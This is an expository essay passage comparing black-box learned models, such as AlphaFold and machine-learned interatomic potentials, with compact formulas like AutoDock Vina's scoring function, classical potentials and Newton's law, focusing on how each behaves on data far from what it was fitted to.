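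Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested prediction methods on 92 fold-switching proteins, using more than 280,000 predictions. AlphaFold 2's training data probably included both folds of all 92 proteins, and AlphaFold 3's probably included both folds of 78. A method succeeded on a protein only if its predictions included both folds.

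| Method | Proteins with both folds predicted, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard settings | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for protein complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3, with binding partners where possible | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF, which masks parts of the alignment | 7 |
| AF-cluster, which splits the alignment into small groups of similar sequences | 18 |
| All methods together | 32 |

Selecting the AF-cluster structures with the highest confidence scores raised the share that matched neither measured fold from about 30% to nearly 70%.

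AlphaFold succeeded on only one of seven proteins outside the training data, after about 280,000 more predictions. That rate is much lower than 32 of 92, but if the true success rate were still 35%, a sample of seven would contain at most one success about 23% of the time. Five of the seven are also distant relatives of RfaH, so they are hardly independent.

One of the others, BCCIPα, isn't known to switch folds. Its sequence is 80% identical to that of BCCIPβ, a protein with a completely different structure, and AlphaFold gives it BCCIPβ's structure. Researchers measured BCCIPα's structure while it was bound to another protein, so it might take the predicted shape on its own. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) reports the same error for pro-interleukin-18, an immune protein with an extra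 segment that the body later cuts off. AlphaFold 2 and 3 both confidently give it the shape of the trimmed version, which was probably in their training data.

Experiments on RfaH itself are stronger evidence of memorisation. When Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues ran AlphaFold 2 without recycling, it used the alignment to predict the β-sheet form of the tail. With recycling, the tail gradually turned into helices, even though the alignment still led to a sheet at each step. When the researchers then supplied only the tail's sequence, without related sequences, all 25 predictions were helical. The isolated tail forms a β-sheet in the laboratory, so the network appears to have reproduced a stored structure that was wrong for the tail on its own.

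CFold allowed a more direct test because its training data lacked most of these alternative folds. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used it to generate between 1,300 and 4,300 structures for each of eight fold switchers. It predicted all the folds that were in its training data. Of the seven alternatives that weren't, it predicted one with high confidence at Schafer and Porter's TM-score cutoff of 0.6, and none at the 0.8 that Bryant and Noé required. AlphaFold 2, which had probably trained on these alternatives, gets seven of the eight proteins right.

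Another possible explanation is that CFold learned less about folding in general from its smaller training set of more than 50,000 structures. Schafer and Porter think this unlikely, since OpenFold did almost as well with 10,000 structures as with the full set. But that comparison used ordinary proteins and briefly trained networks, which Ahdritz and colleagues warn hadn't learned the less common kinds of local structure. It is therefore still unclear whether 50,000 structures are enough for fold switching. Schafer and Porter say the most solid test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on everything except the alternative folds, but that would take a lot of computing.

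More recent methods have improved on these results mainly by making better use of the training data. CF-random gives AlphaFold 2 very few related sequences at a time, which makes it more likely to associate the protein with other structures it has stored. Lee and Porter, whose group developed the method, report that it predicts fold switchers more reliably than earlier AlphaFold-based methods. They also found that Apple's SimpleFold, which doesn't use alignments, missed the alternative folds of two well-known fold switchers, which AlphaFold-based methods can predict.

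Other new models, such as Microsoft's BioEmu, learn from simulations as well as measured structures. BioEmu generates a collection of conformations for each protein. Lee and Porter are hopeful about this approach because it may not need a measured structure for every conformation. They add that it is most likely to work if the conformation occurs in the training data, so it is still unclear how well such models predict unfamiliar folds.

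The physics-based alternative is molecular dynamics, which calculates the forces on all the atoms and moves them forward in tiny steps. It doesn't depend on earlier examples of a fold, but fold switching often takes seconds or longer. Each step covers two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one second takes about 500 trillion steps. Researchers use shortcuts to explore the route between two known folds, but according to Lee and Porter, no one has yet discovered a new fold by simulation. Several simulations also gave RfaH's isolated tail the helical form, as AlphaFold 2 did, although experiments show a sheet. The learned models perform poorly on fold switchers outside their training data, but the physics-based method isn't clearly better.

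### Small molecules and altered binding sites

Most drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that fit into a pocket on a protein. A ligand's position and orientation in the pocket are its pose. AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the protein's structure and the ligand's pose together. This is a rare protein prediction task in which these black-box models can be compared with a method based on compact laws.

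AutoDock Vina, a widely used docking program, takes a known protein structure, tries many poses of the ligand and scores each with a formula. It considers pairs of atoms, one from the protein and one from the ligand. If $d$ is the gap between their surfaces in ångströms, negative when they overlap, the pair contributes

$$-0.0356\,e^{-(d/0.5)^2} - 0.00516\,e^{-((d-3)/2)^2} + 0.840\,R(d) - 0.0351\,H(d) - 0.587\,B(d).$$

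The first two terms reward atoms for being close. $R$ equals $d^2$ when the atoms overlap and 0 otherwise, so it penalises clashes. $H$ rewards contact between two water-repelling atoms, and $B$ rewards hydrogen bonds. Both range from 0 to 1. Vina adds up the scores of all the pairs. To estimate how strongly the ligand binds, it divides the total by $1 + 0.0585N$, where $N$ is the number of rotatable bonds in the ligand. A lower score is better.

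A person can work out from Vina's formula how it will score a new situation. If someone replaces the amino acids lining a pocket with bulky ones that fill it, and the ligand stays where it was, each pair of atoms that overlaps by 2 Å adds a penalty of 3.36, which cancels the reward from nearly six perfect hydrogen bonds. Vina would therefore reject the old pose even on an unfamiliar protein.

In 2025, Masters and co-authors tested co-folding models by altering binding sites so that the ligand should no longer fit. According to Lee and Porter's summary, models such as AlphaFold 3 confidently put the ligand in the same place whatever the surrounding amino acids are. This suggests that the models reproduce a memorised ligand position for a familiar protein, regardless of whether the pocket can still hold the ligand.

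The test is severe, because natural proteins rarely have a familiar sequence everywhere except in the binding site. A model could fail it and still do well on the new proteins that drug developers care about. Vina's formula does not guarantee a good prediction either. Vina usually treats the protein as rigid and does not model water molecules explicitly. If someone removes everything in a pocket that held the ligand, Vina will still return its best-scoring pose, and the user has to notice that the score is poor.

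Comparisons on real complexes are more informative. In an early one, the PoseBusters tests of 2023, the learned docking program DiffDock placed more ligands close to their true positions than Vina did on an older set of well-studied complexes, but fewer on complexes published after DiffDock's training data. The learned programs in these tests were weakest on proteins unlike those they had trained on. However, many of DiffDock's poses were physically impossible, for example because atoms overlapped. If those poses don't count as successes, Vina did better on both sets.

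AlphaFold 3 then overtook Vina on the PoseBusters complexes, even though it had only the protein's sequence and Vina had the measured structure. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* reports that AlphaFold 3 also beat some dedicated docking tools at predicting poses in the 2024 CASP round, but that predictions of binding strength were "totally unreliable".

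Those averages combine familiar and unfamiliar targets. Runs N' Poses, a 2025 benchmark, separated them by sorting newly published complexes by how closely they resembled the training data. The accuracy of AlphaFold 3 and similar models fell as the resemblance decreased. That decline shows memorisation or something close to it, but it is a reversal only if Vina does better on the least familiar complexes. A fair comparison also depends on which protein structure Vina is given. The measured structure usually comes from the same complex that Vina is trying to predict, so its pocket is already the right shape for the ligand. For a new target, Vina might have to use a structure predicted by AlphaFold.

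Newer models may make the answer for AlphaFold 3 less important. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company and sister of Google DeepMind, announced in February 2026 that its new system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult benchmark of generalisation to new protein–ligand pairs. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes an open co-folding model released with 717 new ligand-bound structures for testing such models. Running Vina on the same structures would be an easy way to check whether a reversal remains.

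Antibodies are difficult for a different reason. An antibody and its antigen don't share a long evolutionary history in which matching changes could build up, so an alignment gives little information about where they touch. In the 2024 round of CASP, more than 30% of the targets made of several chains were very hard, particularly those pairing an antibody with its antigen. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that each group got only about a quarter of these hard targets right.

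### Whether AlphaFold learned the physics of folding

A protein tends to settle into the conformation with the lowest free energy, which depends on the energy of its atoms and the number of arrangements available to them. If AlphaFold had learned a good approximation to this free energy, it should do well on proteins unlike any in its training data, because the same physics applies to all proteins.

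In 2022, Roney and Ovchinnikov argued that AlphaFold 2 had learned an energy function for protein structures. In their account, the alignment gets the network close to the right structure, and the energy function guides it the rest of the way. They tested this by giving AlphaFold 2 candidate structures instead of an alignment and using its output to rank them. The ranking was good at picking out accurate structures, and the network couldn't have relied on coevolution because it had no alignment.

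The same year, Outeiral and co-authors reached a more sceptical conclusion with a different test. They compared the intermediate structures that several prediction programs produce on the way to an answer with experiments on how real proteins fold. The programs' paths contained some information about real folding, but a trivial classifier based on features such as chain length did better.

These findings are compatible, because a function can have its lowest point in the right place without describing the route there, and nothing in AlphaFold's training rewarded a realistic route. The fold-switching study by Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues is a more direct challenge because it applied the ranking method itself. AlphaFold 2 correctly identified the more stable of a protein's two measured folds 50% of the time, no better than chance.

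That was a very demanding test, though, because a protein that switches folds easily must have two folds of similar energy, and even a fairly accurate energy function could rank them in the wrong order. The true order can also depend on temperature or on a binding partner. The result rules out an energy function precise enough to predict fold switching, but not a cruder one that separates plausible structures from implausible ones. A cruder function would fit most of the evidence, including OpenFold's success on withheld folds, although the helical predictions for RfaH's isolated tail suggest that memorization can override it.

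No formula or short set of equations that a person could work through predicts a protein's fold from its sequence with anything like AlphaFold's accuracy. The underlying physics is known, but computing a structure from it takes an enormous simulation. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI coding agents could predict structures themselves within a fixed time. They did reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't. Protein folding therefore has no compact law that could outperform the black box on unfamiliar proteins.

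## Learned atomic potentials far from their training structures

In atomic simulation, unlike protein folding, short formulas and black boxes do the same job. Both calculate the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. A function that does this is called a potential, and a learned potential is one that researchers have fitted by machine learning. Most potentials add up a contribution from each atom:

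$$E = \sum_i E_i, \qquad \mathbf{f}_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{r}_i}.$$

The contribution $E_i$ depends on the elements and positions of the atoms near atom $i$. The force $\mathbf{f}_i$ points in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. Molecular dynamics simulations use these forces to move the atoms step by step.

Researchers usually fit learned potentials to density functional theory (DFT), a quantum calculation of how electrons arrange themselves around a given set of atoms. They use potentials because DFT is too slow for large or long simulations. But DFT needs no examples of similar structures, so researchers can run it on almost any arrangement of atoms, including ones nobody has ever made, and measure a potential's extrapolation error directly. Climate scientists can't do this for projections of 2100. DFT is itself an approximation, so these tests measure how well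 a potential reproduces DFT, not how well it matches nature.

Small errors can grow during a simulation. A slightly wrong force moves the atoms to slightly wrong positions, and the potential calculates the next forces from those positions. If they are less like the training data, the next error will probably be larger. Errors that make the energy too low are especially harmful, because atoms move towards lower energy. If a potential gives an unrealistic arrangement a very low energy, a simulation can fall into it and stay there. A test on a fixed list of structures will miss the problem if that arrangement isn't on the list.

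### Three compact formulas

The simplest potentials treat each pair of atoms separately. Hernandez, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Fast, accurate, and transferable many-body interatomic potentials by symbolic regression*, give this one for argon, with distances in ångströms and energies in electronvolts (eV):

$$E_i = \sum_j \left(\frac{49304}{r_{ij}^{12}} - \frac{34.9}{r_{ij}^{6}}\right).$$

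The first term pushes atoms apart when they are very close, and the second pulls them together at longer distances. For two atoms, the terms balance at 3.76 Å.

In a metal, each bond gets weaker as an atom gains neighbours, and a pair potential can't represent this. Embedded-atom potentials can. The Sutton–Chen version for copper is

$$E_i = \sum_j \frac{644.52}{r_{ij}^{9}} - \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{527.62}{r_{ij}^{6}}}.$$

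Because of the square root, twelve neighbours at a given distance attract an atom only twice as strongly as three would.

Carbon and silicon also form bonds at preferred angles. The Tersoff bond-order potential handles this by adjusting the strength of each bond:

$$V_{ij} = f(r_{ij})\big[V_R(r_{ij}) - b_{ij}V_A(r_{ij})\big], \qquad b_{ij} = (1+\zeta_{ij}^{\eta})^{-\delta}.$$

$V_R$ and $V_A$ are the repulsion and attraction at a given distance, and $f$ decreases to zero at a cutoff. The number $\zeta_{ij}$ increases with the number of competing neighbours and depends on their angles to the bond, while $\eta$ and $\delta$ are positive constants. A bond with no competitors has $b_{ij} = 1$, its full strength. *Generalizing Abell–Tersoff bond-order potential* (Kohata, 2026) points out that reducing a bond's surroundings to one number loses information. For example, the potential can give a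 bond the same strength in two different flat arrangements of a methane molecule.

A learned potential replaces classical formulas with a much more flexible function, often a neural network, that takes a detailed description of each atom's neighbours as input. Universal potentials, also called foundation potentials, are trained on a huge range of materials and are meant to work on new ones without further fitting. *Generalizability of Functional Forms for Interatomic Potential Models Discovered by Symbolic Regression* (Hernandez and Mueller, 2022) reports that learned potentials typically run 100 to 1,000 times slower than classical formulas, so the formulas are still useful even where they are less accurate.

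### New molecules from familiar parts

Chemistry allows a clean test of how models handle new combinations of familiar parts. In *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026) trained potentials on simulated motions of small molecules and tested them on different molecules with the same kinds of parts. The table compares errors on the new molecules with errors on new snapshots of the training molecules. Its figures for MACE, a widely used neural network, are for a version trained from scratch.

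| Training molecules | Test molecules | Error relative to familiar molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of 2–6 carbon atoms | Chains of 7–13 carbon atoms | Many potentials still predict forces well |
| Alcohols and aldehydes | Carboxylic acids | MACE: over 10 times larger for forces, over 100 times for energies |
| Molecules with one acid group | Molecules with two acid groups | MACE: almost 10 times larger for forces, about 1,000 times for energies |
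| Molecules with two acid groups or two amine groups | Amino acids, with one of each | Larger, but by less than in the two rows above |
| Molecules with one acid group | Alcohols and aldehydes | Typically about 10 times larger for forces |

For simulations of a single molecule, the energy errors matter less than their size suggests. If a potential overestimates the molecule's energy by the same amount in every configuration, the forces are unaffected, because they depend only on how the energy changes as atoms move. The force errors are more serious. For a six-carbon carboxylic acid, all six potentials examined predicted the forces well on the carbon chain but poorly on the acid group. On the worst atoms, the error in the force's magnitude was nearly as large as the force itself.

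Even a potential that had learned the underlying physics might fail on the acids, contrary to the benchmark's premise that it could handle every test molecule. An acid group contains the hydroxyl group of an alcohol and the double-bonded oxygen of an aldehyde, but both are attached to the same carbon, where they alter each other's electrons. Nourollah and colleagues acknowledge that new local chemistry is also part of the difficulty in the reverse task. Neither adding more varied training molecules nor starting from a foundation potential closed the gap for the acids. Accuracy on familiar molecules did not reliably predict which potential would do best on the new ones.

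### Forces that are too weak

Many universal potentials underestimate energies and forces in unfamiliar structures, an error called softening. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them on surfaces, crystal defects, vibrations and moving ions, and found mostly underestimates. The potentials' training data came largely from calculations in which atoms settle into a stable crystal, so it contained few structures with high energies and strong forces.

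To see how general the effect was, the researchers took 1,000 compounds that were absent from the training data and simulated each at 1,000 K to displace the atoms. They plotted the predicted forces against the DFT forces and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean no systematic error. For all three potentials, the slope was below 1 in more than 90% of the compounds. Vibration frequencies were also too low in more than 90% of 229 materials, as expected if the modeled bonds between atoms were not stiff enough.

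Softening can badly distort predictions about batteries, which depend on ions hopping through a crystal. Across 470 paths for magnesium ions, the average error in the energy barrier ranged from 0.30 eV for the best potential to 0.49 eV for the worst, and most predicted barriers were too low. The hopping rate depends exponentially on the barrier, so at room temperature a barrier 0.3 eV too low makes the predicted rate about 100,000 times too high.

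Learned weather forecasts also underestimate extremes, but part of that shortfall is unavoidable when several outcomes are still possible. When a learned potential underestimates the DFT energy, the whole shortfall is error, because the positions of the atoms determine that energy. But the error is regular, and Deng and colleagues could remove much of it with a correction based on a single DFT calculation.

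### High pressure, thin wires and a buried atom

Pressure is a convenient test because researchers can increase it in steps. In *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure*, Loew, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) found that universal potentials became considerably less accurate as pressure rose from 0 to 150 GPa, which is slightly more than the pressure at the bottom of the Earth's mantle. In a larger benchmark from October 2026, *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials*, De Breuck and Marques report that five published potentials agreed to within 0.012 eV per atom at 25 GPa but had errors between 0.4 and 5 eV per atom at 150 GPa. For comparison, it takes about 3.5 eV to pull an atom out of solid copper.

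The cause seems to be missing training data, not an inability of neural networks to represent compressed matter. A new potential that De Breuck and Marques trained on both ordinary and high-pressure structures had an error of just 0.021 eV per atom at 150 GPa.

Thin structures are difficult for the opposite reason to closely packed ones, because their atoms have too few neighbours. Zanineli, Focassio and Schleder (2026), in *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, tested 26 pretrained potentials on zirconium dioxide, from solid crystals to the wires one atom thick that form when two grains are pulled apart. The best potential had a typical force error of 0.197 eV/Å, which is above the levels usually recommended for reliable simulation, even though the researchers had removed every structure with a force above 3 eV/Å. Its largest errors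 were in the wires and the narrow necks that form before them. The potentials with the smallest average errors did not always predict physical properties best.

*Dyna-Mat* (2026) gives another example of scores that don't carry over. It sorted foundation potentials into tiers and ran simulations with them. Higher tiers reproduced the spacing between atoms better, but the median pressure error rose from 0.82 GPa in tier 1 to 3.40 GPa in tier 4. Most of the increase came from one family of potentials, and tier 4 was the best on pure metals.

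One test appears to show a reversal. In *Migration as a Probe*, Cao and Clancy (2025) studied a chromium atom moving through antimony telluride, a layered crystal with gaps between its layers. They trained a MACE network from scratch on about 20,000 arrangements of this material and compared it with a MACE foundation model, both as published and after further training on the material.

Moving along a gap between layers involves fairly familiar arrangements, and DFT gives an energy barrier of 0.34 eV. The network trained from scratch overestimated this barrier by more than 4 eV and the foundation potential by about 0.7 eV, while the better of the two retrained versions was off by only 0.16 eV. On ordinary test structures, the network trained from scratch had an energy error of 0.001 eV per atom, or 0.12 eV for all 120 atoms in a training simulation, so the standard test gave little indication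 of a 4 eV error.

Pushing the chromium atom deep into a layer distorts the crystal far more. The network trained from scratch had the smallest barrier error of the four on this path, while the other three greatly overestimated the barrier. Cao and Clancy attribute this to luck, because the network's energies were wrong nearly everywhere and happened to be less wrong there. That seems right, since nothing about its training would explain good predictions on the hard path and terrible ones on the easy path. A reversal found in a single case can therefore mislead, as someone who had tested only the deep path might have concluded that pre-training hurts extrapolation.

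The foundation potential predicted too high a barrier on the easy path. Cao and Clancy also describe this error as softening, but softening would have made the barrier too low, so the error must have had some other cause.

### Compact formulas on unfamiliar structures

None of these tests included a compact potential, so they show that black boxes can fail far from their training data but not that a formula would have done better. The most direct attempts to find good compact potentials use symbolic regression on copper. Hernandez and colleagues searched for formulas built from arithmetic operations, powers and sums over neighbouring atoms. They trained on only 75 DFT snapshots of solid and liquid copper, each with 32 atoms. One of the resulting formulas, GP1, is

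$$E_i = \sum_j \big(r^{\,10.21-5.47r} - 0.21^{\,r}\big) f(r) + \frac{0.97}{\sum_j 0.33^{\,r} f(r)},$$

where $r$ is the distance to neighbour $j$ and $f$ again fades to zero at a cutoff.

The training data contained no surfaces, where atoms have fewer neighbours than inside the metal. GP1 still predicted the energies of three copper surfaces with errors of 1–8%, and a slightly longer formula, GP2, had errors of 10–14%. Older embedded-atom potentials fitted to DFT gave energies 40–50% too low for the same surfaces. This is extrapolation by a compact formula, but the older potentials were also formulas, so the comparison does not show an advantage over black-box models.

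The study mentions one black box, a neural network designed for copper surfaces. It was much more accurate on surfaces than the formulas GP1 and GP2, but its training data included tens of thousands of surfaces and clusters, so it wasn't extrapolating. The formulas hadn't been fitted to the energy needed to remove one atom from the crystal. GP2's error on that energy was 0.002 eV, compared with 0.138 eV for GP1 and 0.146 eV for the network. GP2's result is impressive, but one property is not enough to establish a reversal, particularly when the two formulas' errors differ so much.

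Hernandez and Mueller later refitted the copper formulas to seven other metals. The formulas transferred well to silver, nickel and palladium, which are chemically similar to copper. They also compared the copper formulas, which have 19 to 26 building blocks, with a newer embedded-atom formula that has 85. The longer formula was slightly better on the energies, forces and stresses used for fitting, but the shorter formulas were more accurate on average on other properties, such as vibrations and defects.

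This pattern is close to a reversal, and Hernandez and Mueller attribute it to simplicity. But Sutton–Chen was the shortest formula, with 15 building blocks, and it did worse than the copper formulas on nearly every metal, so being short evidently isn't enough. The search also used building blocks chosen to resemble known physics, and that choice may explain the result as much as length does.

A compact formula can also have large errors far from equilibrium. Varughese, Loeffler and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Interpretable Interatomic Potentials via Symbolic Regression and Reinforcement Learning*, tested the Sutton–Chen formula on copper structures at increasing distances from equilibrium. Its average force error grew from 1.2 to 16.5 eV/Å. The two formulas they developed had errors of 1.1 and 0.7 eV/Å on the most disordered structures, but the training data for these formulas included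 those structures. For one boundary between copper crystals, all three formulas predicted more than three times the DFT energy. These comparisons did not include a neural network.

Carbon allows a more direct comparison. In *Carbon phase diagram with empirical and machine learned interatomic potentials*, Marchant, Karasulu and Pártay (2022) applied the same procedure to the Tersoff potential, another classical formula called EDIP, and the learned potential GAP-20. The procedure starts from random arrangements of atoms and finds the stable ones without a list of candidate crystals. With all three potentials, carbon correctly froze into graphite at low pressure and diamond at higher pressure.

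GAP-20's training structures were all at zero pressure, yet its phase diagram matched experiments closely up to 200 GPa. One reason may be that a potential's input is atomic positions, not pressure. Diamond is so stiff that 200 GPa shortens its bonds by less than a tenth, and atoms in a hot liquid at zero pressure sometimes come that close to each other. At higher pressures, GAP-20 predicted a strained form of diamond and then, above 800 GPa, a different crystal. DFT did not confirm that either was stable.

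GAP-20 was also wrong about graphite at low pressure. It had several preferred spacings between the layers, and the one with the lowest energy was 3.8 Å instead of about 3.35 Å. Its developers had tested it by placing eight carbon atoms at random and letting them settle. *An Accurate and Transferable Machine Learning Potential for Carbon* (2020) reports that GAP-20's energies agreed with DFT for the vast majority of the resulting structures. A potential can evidently pass such a test and still have false minima that a more thorough search will find.

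### Failing gracefully is different from being accurate

The Tersoff formula has no false spacings between graphite layers because it leaves out long-range forces, including the weak attraction between the layers, and so can't predict their spacing at all. Its behaviour is reasonable in that it gives no absurd results, but it is no more useful than GAP-20 to someone who needs the spacing.

Silicon shows the same difference. Kohata placed eight silicon atoms at random in 2,000 boxes and let them settle under two learned potentials, GAP and ACE. Both correctly predicted the most common energy of the resulting structures, which the classical formulas in an earlier study had failed to do. But both also gave a few absurd structures a lower energy than the diamond structure, silicon's true stable form. The atoms in GAP's absurd structures were all more than 3.6 Å apart, while those in ACE's were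 packed far too tightly. A simulation that reached one of these structures would be worthless, even if the potential were accurate on average.

The classical formulas usually avoid such failures because of how they behave at the extremes. In the argon formula, the repulsion grows as $1/r^{12}$ when two atoms approach, so they can't collapse into each other whatever the training data contained. A neural network doesn't guarantee this unless its designers build it in, as Kohata does in a generalised version of Tersoff's formula. In carbon simulations above 300 GPa, ACE became numerically unstable.

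Graceful failure is useful when the alternative is a simulation that breaks down after an hour, but it can also hide errors that a breakdown would make obvious. A simulation that runs smoothly on forces that are wrong by 16 eV/Å may produce a plausible result that nobody questions.

Short formulas can also fail far from their training data. The last term in GP1 divides by a sum over neighbours. As an atom leaves the metal, that sum approaches zero and the energy rises to infinity, so under this formula copper could never evaporate. GP1 predicts surfaces well but is useless for atoms that leave them. Unlike GAP-20's false spacings, this failure can be found by reading the formula, without running a simulation.

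### Warnings from the potential itself

Users can't read a black box's limits, but a good warning might be almost as useful, because they could run DFT on the doubtful structures and trust the potential on the rest. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer, October 2026) tests this idea by adding three kinds of warning to two foundation versions of MACE. The first measures how far a structure is from the nearest training examples in the network's internal representation. The second is a small additional network that learns to predict the size of the error. The third gives the potential 16 to 64 separate final layers and measures how much their predictions differ.

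The warnings were trained on large collections of inorganic crystals, then applied to seven datasets of molecules sticking to surfaces, without any examples from the new task. A useful warning should be higher where the error is larger. The rank correlation between warning and error, which would be 1 for a perfect ordering and around 0 for a useless one, reached 0.76 in the best case.

In other cases the correlation was negative, so the potential tended to be more accurate where the warning was stronger. With the less capable MACE and the smaller training set, disagreement between final layers correlated negatively with error on four of the seven datasets. With the better potential and more data, the number fell to one. The datasets that remained difficult contained medium-sized organic molecules, which are very unlike inorganic crystals. The warnings were therefore least reliable for some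 of the structures where users would particularly need them.

The sizes of the predicted errors were even less reliable than their ranking. The study scores the gap between stated and true confidence levels from 0 (perfect) to 0.5. The score was at most about 0.1 on familiar crystals, but for some of the warning methods it averaged more than 0.35 on the new datasets. Those methods can still help a user choose which structures to check first, but not decide whether an error is small enough to ignore.

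Further training on examples from the two hardest datasets made all the correlations positive and greatly improved the confidence levels, but it required DFT calculations for hundreds of similar molecules. A researcher working on a new kind of material won't have those at the start. They would need to check at least a few structures with DFT before relying on either the potential or its warnings.

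## Compact laws that failed beyond their data

Symbolic regression produced the copper formulas only a few years ago, so they have been tested little. Scientists have tested Newton's law of gravitation for more than three centuries, including on planets discovered after Newton published it in 1687.

### Neptune and Mercury

The most famous of these tests first looked like a failure of Newton's law. By the 1840s, Uranus was more than an arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) from the position the law predicted, even after astronomers allowed for the pull of the known planets. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the law was right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the difference. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle searched that part of the sky from Berlin and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. John Couch Adams had made a similar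 calculation in England.

Le Verrier overestimated Neptune's distance and mass. He put it at an average of 36.2 astronomical units (AU) from the Sun, where 1 AU is the Earth's average distance, and gave it about 36 times the Earth's mass. The true figures are 30.1 AU and 17 Earth masses. The errors partly cancelled, because a heavier planet farther away can pull on Uranus about as hard as a lighter, closer one.

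Mercury's orbit was harder to explain. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves round by about 575 arcseconds a century relative to the stars (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532, which leaves 43 unexplained. Le Verrier, who discovered the discrepancy in 1859, proposed another unseen planet, close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades, and a few reported seeing it, but no such planet exists.

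In 1894, the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016. The altered law is just as compact and matches Mercury's observed motion. But it would move the Moon's closest point to the Earth by about an extra 140 arcseconds a century, and better calculations of the Moon's motion soon ruled that out.

Einstein's general relativity solved the problem in 1915. It moves the perihelion, on each orbit, by an extra angle of

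$$\Delta\phi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a(1-e^2)},$$

where $M$ is the Sun's mass, $c$ is the speed of light, $a$ is the planet's average distance and $e$ measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 per century, with no constant adjusted to fit.

The same term is less than a thousandth of an arcsecond per century for Neptune, because it shrinks as $a$ grows. Extrapolating Newton's law outward to Neptune was therefore safe, even though Neptune was further out than any planet then known, much as the pendulum law extends to longer strings but not to wider swings. Even for Mercury, the unexplained 43 arcseconds are only about one part in 12 million of the angle the planet covers in a century.

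### A rule that fitted Uranus and missed Neptune

Le Verrier and Adams both took their first guess at the new planet's distance from the Titius–Bode rule, which dates from 1766. In AU, the rule is

$$a = 0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^n,$$

with $n = 0$ for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury is an exception and gets 0.4 alone.

| Body | Discovered | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
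| Mercury | Known in 1766 | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | Known in 1766 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | Known in 1766 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mars | Known in 1766 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | Known in 1766 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0 |
| Saturn | Known in 1766 | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% |
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% |
| Pluto | 1930 | 77.2 | 39.5 | +95% |

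The Titius–Bode rule successfully predicted the distances from the Sun of two bodies that nobody had seen: Uranus, beyond the known planets, and Ceres, in a gap between them. An astronomer in 1801 had good reason to take the rule seriously, but its prediction for Neptune was off by almost 9 AU.

The Titius–Bode rule had no known mechanism behind it, and no physical condition changed between Uranus and Neptune that would explain its failure at Neptune. Planets whose orbits are too close disturb one another, so the ones that remain tend to be spaced out, with wider gaps further from the Sun. In 1998, Wayne Hayes and Scott Tremaine generated random planetary systems with a minimum spacing between neighbours, and rules of the Titius–Bode type fitted those systems about as well as they fit the real one. The rule therefore seems to be a rough consequence of spacing, and such rough regularities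 don't predict the distance of the next planet.

### Epidemics that refused to be symmetrical

In 1840, the English statistician William Farr noticed that deaths in a smallpox epidemic had risen and fallen along a roughly symmetrical bell curve. If $x_t$ is the number of cases in year $t$, a bell curve has the property that

$$\frac{x_{t+1}/x_t}{x_t/x_{t-1}} = K$$

for some constant $K$ below 1. Each year's growth factor is the last one multiplied by $K$, so growth slows steadily and then turns into decline.

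*Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* reviews a forecast that applied this law to American AIDS cases up to 1987, with $K = 0.8647$. The fitted curve showed cases growing by 31% in 1987 and 14% in 1988, then starting to fall in 1989. The forecasters expected 21,978 new cases in 1988, 921 in 1995, and about 200,000 over the whole epidemic.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had counted 206,392 AIDS cases by the end of 1991 and more than 500,000 by October 1995, with over 70,000 reported in 1995 alone. The CDC widened its definition of AIDS in 1993, but that change can't account for a gap that large.

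The bell curve had fitted the early data closely, but the forecast was extremely sensitive to $K$. With $K = 0.95$ and the same growth in 1987, cases would have peaked in 1992 at about 35,000 a year. The data were also incomplete. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, surveyed national forecasts and estimated that surveillance captured only about two thirds of all cases of AIDS and other fatal HIV-related illnesses. Missing the same share every year would not have affected $K$, but late reports reduce the most recent counts most, which makes growth seem to slow too soon.

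More fundamentally, the curve contained no information about new infections, which typically lead to AIDS only after many years. Forecasts that omit this information can be too high or too low. Some that extended the upward trend in AIDS cases were too high, mainly because new infections among gay men had fallen sharply from 1983–85. A method that used infection rates was much more accurate for 1990.

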